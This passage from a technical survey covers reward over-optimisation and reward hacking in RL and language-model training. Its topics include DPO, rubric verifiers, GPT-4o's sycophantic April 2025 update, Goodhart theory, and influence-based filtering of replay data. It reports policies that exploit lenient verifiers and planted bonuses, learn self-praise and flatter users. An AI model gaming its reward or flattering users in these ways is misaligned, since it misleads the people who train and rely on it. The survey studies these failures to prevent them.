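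Adding models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share either. If each reward model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and no number of models reduces it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies when averaging can help and also treats failures common to all members as a limit. Random label noise affects each reward model differently, so an ensemble can filter much of it out, but a preference for length or lists comes from data and pretraining that all the members share. This difference is probably why the two earlier studies disagree.

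### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores an answer y as β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting policy and β is a constant, and applies the same loss as reward-model training. An answer therefore counts as better if it has become more likely than it was under the starting policy.

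Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model, such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which controls the strength of the KL constraint, for each method, and GPT-4 judged the results against reference summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Policies with loose constraints often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation, and so was IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

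Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for either formula, and the peak remained after correcting for length. Among models of the same size, the accuracy with which DPO's implicit score predicted preferences had no visible relation to summary quality, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training.

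Theorists have proposed subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the learned reward before optimising it. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), such methods have strong guarantees but are rarely applicable, because the usual way of calculating the uncertainty is impractical for large language models.

### Rubrics graded by language models

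Many developers now grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. They use another language model, the verifier, to check which criteria an answer meets. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier marks the first two criteria as met, the reward is 0.8. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single learned score, but the reward is still a proxy for quality.

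Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

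| Verifier used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria under the weak verifier.

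The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion asked for a drug and its dose, a verifier might credit an answer that gave only the drug.

Even a perfect verifier would not correct errors in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges assessing the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Rubrics that mostly reward the presence of certain points reward a policy for adding material but do little to penalise false or irrelevant statements. The evidence for this explanation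 is correlational, and the reference judges are language models.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of known flaws by building them into the reward. A clean judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two data sets. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score stalled or fell while the total reward kept rising.

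The delay varied widely. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the self-praise bonus at about step 478. It tended to exploit features sooner when they more often accompanied good answers early in training. In these cases, the proxy's initial correlation with quality appears to help the policy find the flaw, because training on good answers also makes the feature more common.

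The damage extended to HealthBench. Training on medical questions without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus instead lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored higher than the cleanly trained policy, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same features that the policy had learned to exploit.

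Developers have begun to improve the rubrics as well as the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which removes a random subset of criteria at every step so that the policy does not optimise against a fixed rubric.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

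OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

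A useful extra signal can change which answer training favours, depending on its weight. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.62, so training pushes the policy towards flattery even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals.

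The checks before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users given the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive user data. The user trials shared a weakness with the new reward signal. They relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on them.

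OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight.

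The case is good evidence that approval ratings can mislead both training and testing, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It said each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with only the thumbs signal removed.

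OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to the judgement of expert testers, who were the only reviewers to have noticed a sign of the problem.

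## Why the true objective peaks and then falls

The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe how the gold reward rises and falls, but they don't explain why it falls. Theorists have offered a geometric explanation, in which a policy reaches the limits of what its environment allows and can then raise the proxy only by giving up something else. They have also offered a statistical one, in which the proxy's errors are so large that a policy gains more from exploiting them than from doing its task well.

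### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. At a discount of 0.9, a policy that stays in one state and always takes the same action has a visit frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that state and action, and 0 for every other combination. The expected return is the sum of all visit frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If the repeated action earns 2 each time, the return is 20.

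Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies. The points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and each corner is a policy that never acts at random. Because the return is linear in the frequencies, a reward function corresponds to a direction, and training on it moves the policy as far in that direction as the polytope allows.

Inside the polytope, the path can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. This also raises the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight ahead, so it follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward.

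For example, take a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0). The proxy is x, the true reward is 0.3x + y, and training starts at (0.5, 0.4).

| Stage | Point | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.4) | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Path reaches the edge | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.45 |

At first x rises and y stays the same. Along the edge, each 0.1 increase in x lowers y by 0.2, so the true reward falls by 0.17. It ends up lower than it started, and the path never comes near the best policy, (1, 1), which has a true reward of 1.3.

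Hitting a face doesn't always make the true reward fall. If the true reward were 3x + y, it would rise along the same path, from 1.9 to 4.3 to 4.5. This reward is 18° from the proxy, while 0.3x + y is 73° from it. The true reward falls along this edge only when that angle exceeds about 27°, which is the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the edge.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. As training continues, the path therefore meets faces more nearly head-on, which makes a decline in the true objective more likely. The proof covers only steepest ascent, but they expect most training algorithms to follow it approximately.

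### How often the true reward declined

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the effect is in small gridworlds, decision trees and randomly generated environments. In each one they blended two random reward functions to produce proxies at different distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments.

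Proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to cause larger declines, and closer proxies tended to peak later, though both correlations were modest, at about 0.3. The number of states had no clear effect, so there is no sign that the problem disappears in larger environments. The 19.3% figure shows that declines are common, but it doesn't predict how often a carefully designed proxy would cause one, because it depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, and people don't choose reward functions at random.

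### When to stop

Suppose a designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Training has reached policy A and could continue to policy B. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within that angle would prefer A to B exactly when

(proxy gain from A to B) / (distance from A to B) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

The length counts only the part of the vector that lies along the polytope. Their rule is to stop before the first step that meets this condition. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

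In the triangle, the length is 1 and sin 73° is 0.96. The horizontal stretch gains 1 per unit of distance, which is more than 0.96, so training continues. Moving down the edge gains only 0.2 over a distance of 0.45, or 0.45 per unit, so training stops at (1.3, 0.4), where the true reward peaks.

If θ is an upper limit, no step the rule permits can lower the true reward. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also falls throughout training, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline in true reward.

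The rule is pessimistic, so it can sacrifice true reward. For example, the reward 0.3x − y is also 73° from the proxy, on the other side. Sliding down the edge would raise that reward from −0.01 to 0.45, but the rule forbids it. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. A designer who underestimates θ loses the guarantee. Visit frequencies are also hard to compute in large environments.

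### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, where they expect the proxy to be accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

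Suppose the error under the starting policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A new policy behaves as before 99% of the time and otherwise produces outputs with errors above 1,000. The table compares this case with a more extreme policy and with an error whose tail is exponential, e^(−x).

| Change to the policy | Heavy tail: proxy gain | Heavy tail: KL | Exponential tail: proxy gain | Exponential tail: KL |
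|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 output in 100 has an error above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1 output in 100,000 has an error above 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the proxy gain and remove nearly all the penalty by making its exploits rarer and larger, whereas with the exponential tail the penalty stays about as large as the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily low KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no better at its task than the starting policy, because its behaviour has hardly changed. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

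The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, where making exploits more severe may raise the proxy score more than improving the answers would.

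Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true utility are much less dangerous. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each output's original probability by

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

If X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so weakening the penalty always raises the average true utility. For example, let V and X be normal with variances of 1 and 9. At β = 0.5, the average of V rises by 2 and the average of X by 18. Nine tenths of the proxy gain is error, but the true utility still improves, and halving β doubles the increases in both V and X.

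The error must be independent of the true utility V, and averaging zero at every level of V isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre outputs with large errors. They state that V tends to 0 as selection gets stricter, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because an output with V = 1 needs a smaller error to pass a high threshold than one with lower V. In either case, V stops improving however high the proxy goes.

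### The measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The distribution looked roughly normal for the larger model on 16,000 texts from a chat model, and for the smaller model on random token strings. The larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit for a worthwhile gain. Using the best one for 1% of outputs would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

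This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although the researchers measured only the scores. If so, heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence instead, with the largest errors tending to occur in outputs with low utility. The triangle shows how this can happen, since increasing x along the edge always reduces y. Kwa and colleagues add that a stronger search might still find heavy tails, and that OpenAI's reward models may differ from open ones.

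If heavy tails do occur, a different penalty could help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. In one version, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and drops outputs below the threshold. With a threshold of 0, an output with a reward of 100 gets ten times the weight of one with a reward of 10, compared with e⁹⁰ times under a KL penalty with β = 1.

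Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the proxy gain for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, though not the 1/x³ tail in the example above. The theorem doesn't guarantee any true gain. Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails for their experiments by raising scores to powers of up to 10. With these modified scores, the gold reward didn't rise consistently with the proxy under KL regularisation. Stronger forms of the Rényi penalty made the relationship steadier.

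### Correlation under a base policy

A correlation between proxy and target is weak evidence that the highest proxy scores correspond to high target scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system that gradually changes its user's preferences. Their measure of user satisfaction underestimated this influence but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 versions of the system. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

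*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if optimising it fully can produce a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This happens in the triangle if the path starts at the base policy, because the true reward falls from 0.55 to 0.45.

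They prove a lower bound on the true gain, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the visit frequencies of the new policy and those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true objective could fall. The chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive than KL to rare exploits. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table, χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million.

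The bound uses visit frequencies because small changes in action can add up. For example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can produce very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit frequencies |
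|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. Every penalty in the table prevented failures of this kind, but in pandemic response and glucose control the KL penalty improved on the base policy little or not at all. The results are somewhat optimistic because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder to find without access to the true reward.

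*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition by training a policy against a set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Like the early-stopping rule, this protects against the worst case among the rewards the designer considers possible.

### Does the true reward have only one peak?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more general theorem for policies controlled by a single setting that shifts them steadily towards higher proxy scores. As that setting increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is called the "hacking threshold".

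Not every bounded true reward peaks once and then falls. Suppose the proxy score follows a normal distribution whose mean rises with optimisation, and the true reward varies with the score as a sine wave. The average true reward then rises and falls repeatedly. In numerical work on one type of noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a target that rose, fell and rose again, although they caution that the computation may be unreliable. A single peak is a reasonable first guess, but a designer shouldn't assume that a decline will continue.

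*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy's specification contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, even a small amount of information allows some proxy to be useful if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A safe middle range of optimisation can therefore exist, but these results don't locate it for a particular proxy.

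### What carries over to data selection

The geometry applies exactly to a fixed replay buffer. A sampler gives each stored transition a probability, so the possible sets of probabilities also form a polytope, with one corner for each transition. If each transition has a fixed score and yields a fixed amount of learning progress, the average score and average progress are both linear in these probabilities.

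The triangle can therefore stand for a buffer with three transitions. Their scores are 0, 1 and 1.5, and their learning progress is 0, 1.3 and 0.45. Prioritised replay, without its small constant ε, gives these averages:

| α | Average score | Average learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.55 |

Some selection helps because it avoids the useless transition. Stronger selection favours the third transition over the second because the third has a higher score, even though the second would teach the agent more.

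The tail results also apply to selection from a fixed pool. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average target among items above a threshold returns to the pool's average as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a very light tail and the target has no upper limit, the selected items' average target grows without limit.

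Suppose half the transitions in a large buffer each yield a learning progress of 1 and the other half yield none. Each transition's score is its learning progress plus independent noise. The table shows the share of useful transitions among those scoring above a threshold.

| Threshold | Normal noise, variance 1 | Exponential noise, tail e^(−x) | Power-law noise, tail 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
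| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

Power-law noise produces a peak like the one in reward-model experiments, even without a policy trained on the score. Prioritised replay has no threshold, but raising α has an effect similar to raising one. With the same noise, the useful share of draws rises from 58% at α = 0.6 to about 70% at α = 2, then falls to 59% at α = 2.9 and approaches 50% as α nears 3.

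Independent noise can't make this kind of selection worse than uniform sampling, however heavy its tail. An item with a higher target is always at least as likely to be selected, so the average target of the selected items can fall to the pool's average but not below it. Selection can do worse than uniform replay only if the noise and the target are dependent, as in the three-transition buffer, or if there is a problem outside this model.

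Whether the noise in real TD errors has a heavier tail than the learning progress is an open empirical question. A heavy-tailed TD error isn't enough to show that it does. In the Blind Cliffwalk, the rare large errors came from the reward and were what the agent needed to learn from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the situation benign when the target, here learning progress, has the heavier tail. Clipping the TD errors, as Schaul and colleagues did on Atari, rules out heavy tails.

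These results for a fixed buffer apply to a whole training run only by analogy, because training changes the buffer, its scores and what the agent still has to learn. Importance weights also reduce the influence of the transitions that the sampler favours. So no theorem here shows that an agent's final performance must peak at some value of α. The theorem about KL penalties doesn't transfer either, because it relies on a policy that can make larger and larger errors with smaller and smaller probability, whereas a sampler can't draw an error larger than the largest in its buffer.

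## Measuring what a piece of experience did to the learner

To test whether a score tracks learning progress, researchers need a measure of that progress that doesn't depend on the score. The hindsight oracle provided one in the Blind Cliffwalk, but only because the correct value function was known. In larger problems, the most direct substitute is a record's influence, meaning the difference it made to the trained agent.

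### Leave-one-out influence

Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, define influence as

influence = L(agent trained without the record) − L(agent trained on everything)

where L is any measure of the agent, such as its return. If an agent averages 100 after training on everything and 103 after training without one record, that record has an influence of +3 and did harm.

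An exact calculation would require retraining the agent once for every record. An agent that adds one record per update and trains for I updates would need about I² updates, and I is usually between a thousand and a million. For a simulated humanoid, Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that retraining would take about 462 days even with records removed in groups of 5,000. Removing them one at a time would take more than 6,000 years.

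Retraining also gives noisy estimates. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-IF* that a single record usually has a negligible effect on the final policy, while separate runs differ a lot by chance. Suppose a record changes the expected return by 1, and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100. A researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the record and 80,000 without it to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

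In online reinforcement learning, removing one record would also change the data the agent collects afterward, because each record changes the policy and the policy chooses the later actions. In supervised learning, the rest of the data set stays the same when an example is removed. Researchers studying an online agent can keep the later data fixed or let the agent collect them again, and the two choices can give different values for the record's influence.

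Removing experiences exactly takes little computation when the data is fixed and the values are stored in a table. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a Q-learning agent to drive in a simulator, logged every update, and replayed the log with some updates left out. They focused on "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or straying into the oncoming lane, which made up 22% of the updates in the last part of training. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but the agent replayed without the bad experiences reached it from none. The result was the same when the researchers kept these updates but deleted the penalties.

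Records of bad behaviour can therefore be some of the most useful to a value learner. In one case, a single road departure had lowered the value of driving straight ahead from 41.65 to 32.53, and without that record the agent would have chosen to drive straight ahead. However, the experiment used only one training run, and the researchers did not compare the results with those from removing the same number of ordinary updates. In four of the six training stages, removing the bad experiences changed the number of successful starts by at most two. Irfan and colleagues also note that editing a log differs from retraining, which would change what the agent explores.

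### Influence within one round of PPO

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of changing data by looking at one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a small buffer of records with the current policy, trains on it, discards it and collects a new one. Each record includes an estimate of the action's advantage. PPO makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and those with a negative estimate less likely, while limiting how much the policy changes in one round. Because the buffer stays fixed during a round, Hu and colleagues can ask how much each record contributed to that round's change in the policy.

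They don't measure this change by the return, which varies too much. They use

f(θ) = average of log π(a|s) × Â(s, a)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and Â is the estimated advantage. The average covers states and actions from the policy at the start of the round, so the training buffer can also serve as the evaluation data. The value of f rises when better-than-average actions become more likely.

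A small training step on one record changes f by approximately the step size times the dot product of the gradient of f and the gradient of the record's training objective. The influence score adds up these dot products over all the steps that use the record. For example, suppose a network has two parameters and the gradient of f is (1, 2). A record with gradient (3, −1) has a score of 1 and helps. A record with gradient (−1, −1) has a score of −3 and does harm. Harmful records therefore have negative scores here but positive scores in the leave-one-out formula above. The approach comes from TracIn, a method for supervised learning.

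### What the harmful records had in common

Hu and colleagues examined the records with the most negative scores in FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, and in an empty MiniGrid room where the agent must reach a target. Many contained poor actions with a high estimated advantage, or good actions with a negative one. To check this in FrozenLake, they estimated the true advantage of each action by averaging over many returns. A large share of the most harmful records had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, and these estimates tended to be far from the true value. If an action has a true advantage of −0.3 and an estimated advantage of +0.5, PPO reinforces an action it should discourage.

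The product of the true and estimated advantages is negative whenever their signs disagree. The paper describes the rank correlation between influence and this product as "strongly negative", without giving a figure. The sign is confusing because harmful records have both negative influence and a negative product, which would make the correlation positive. A negative sign makes sense if the correlation uses each record's position in a list from most helpful to most harmful, which is how the accompanying plot orders them.

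The measure f relies on the same advantage estimates that can mislead PPO. The formulas imply that, at the start of a round, the gradient of f equals the average of the records' gradients, so a record's score measures whether it pushes the policy in the same direction as the buffer as a whole. Suppose ten records show the same action in the same state. Seven have an estimated advantage of +1 because they share an error, and three have the correct value of −1. The average is +0.4, so the three correct records get negative scores, and a filter would remove them.

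Hu and colleagues argue that individual errors largely average out as long as PPO is improving the policy. Their results fit this. When they removed records with negative scores and repeated the round, they usually got a better policy, while removing a similar number at random usually gave a worse one. In a driving task, removing the negative-score records failed to help in a round where ordinary PPO also made the policy worse.

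The scores also become less informative late in training. When Hu and colleagues tracked which records taught the agent to slow down behind another car, most scores settled near zero as learning converged, and what remained was mostly noise. Removing the lowest-scoring records at that stage would mostly select for noise, as in regressional Goodhart.

### Filtering out harmful records

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) turns the single-round test into a training method. At the start of each round, it scores the records in the buffer, discards some of those with negative scores, and trains on the rest. It calculates the scores only once per round to save time. Across six tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to match PPO's performance. The table shows the average reduction in rounds for different degrees of filtering.

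| Share of negative-scoring records discarded | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

In LunarLander, discarding every record with a negative score lost most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues also report that such filtering made training less stable and lowered final performance. They suggest this is because the effect of removing several records can differ from the sum of their individual effects. If an agent can learn to avoid the same cliff from either of two records, removing one may do nothing, but removing both could greatly harm its performance. The main results use the best setting for each task, which makes them somewhat optimistic, and each comes from three runs.

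The choice of f also mattered when the researchers trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. With the original f, IIF improved faster at first but levelled off at about the same point as standard PPO. A version that scored whole answers, using the advantage at the last token, reached a better result in about a quarter of the training time. The final test used a different toxicity detector and different prompts from training, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit the reward.

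### Following a record over several rounds

A record can do harm in one round and turn out to be useful later. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found records that helped stabilise the lander and looked harmful over one round but beneficial over several. One-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

Their method, RL-IF, estimates what would happen if training skipped one use of a record and then continued, including the collection of new data. It follows Δ, the resulting shift in the policy's parameters. This shift starts as the step that training would have taken on the record, with the opposite sign. Each later update changes it to

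new Δ = AΔ + BΔ₀

where Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the current round. The term AΔ is the optimisation effect, which describes how later training steps shrink, stretch or turn the shift. The term BΔ₀ is the sampling effect, which arises because a different policy collects different data. It is zero in the round that contains the removed record, since the agent has already collected that buffer. The final score is the dot product of Δ with the gradient of an evaluation function like that of Hu and colleagues, but based on the final policy.

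For a single parameter, A is 1 minus the step size times the average curvature of the loss. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, A is 0.8, and a shift of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.016 after five updates in the same round. If the shift is 0.05 at the start of the next round and B is 0.1, the first update reduces it to 0.045, compared with 0.04 without the sampling effect. With many parameters, A can also change the direction of the shift, so a record that looked harmful at first can end up scoring favourably. The calculation runs backwards from the final policy and can score every record in a single pass.

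Liu and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining. For two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they drew 100 random groups of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each group, and compared the average change with the group's total score. In FrozenLake, they compared the scores directly with leave-one-out effects estimated from 256 retraining runs. The retrained agents collected new data in all three tasks. The table gives rank correlations for the robots and ordinary correlations for FrozenLake.

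| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

RL-IF is better than TracIn on the robots, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise from retraining, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect estimator. These scores may be good enough to pick out a harmful group more often than chance, but they give little information about any single record.

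The sampling effect made almost no difference on the robots but a large difference in FrozenLake, although the FrozenLake estimates for the other two methods are imprecise. Training in FrozenLake used a step size 50 times larger, and its loss had far less curvature, which damps the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays limited, but their proof assumes that the step size shrinks from round to round. They leave open when the effect becomes dominant.

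### Results of multi-round filtering

RINSE, the filtering method built on RL-IF, trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, and removes the most harmful. It then returns to the policy it had before those rounds and retrains on the remaining records, without collecting new data. It uses only the optimisation effect, because that takes less compute. The table shows the data and time each method needed to match the performance of standard PPO, as a percentage of what standard PPO needed.

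| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE needed the least data in every task, but scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer. It therefore took longer overall than standard PPO in Ant and FrozenLake. It is most useful when data is expensive to collect, as with a physical robot.

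Better influence estimates may not explain the whole gain, because RINSE also ends a window early if the agent's return falls, so that the final policy remains a reasonable reference. With a fixed window, agents learned slowly and erratically in Ant and BipedalWalker, two of the tasks where RINSE raised the peak return most. Looking more than about five rounds ahead brought no further gain. Strong filtering was again risky, since discarding half or all of the records with negative scores in HalfCheetah gave worse final results than no filtering.

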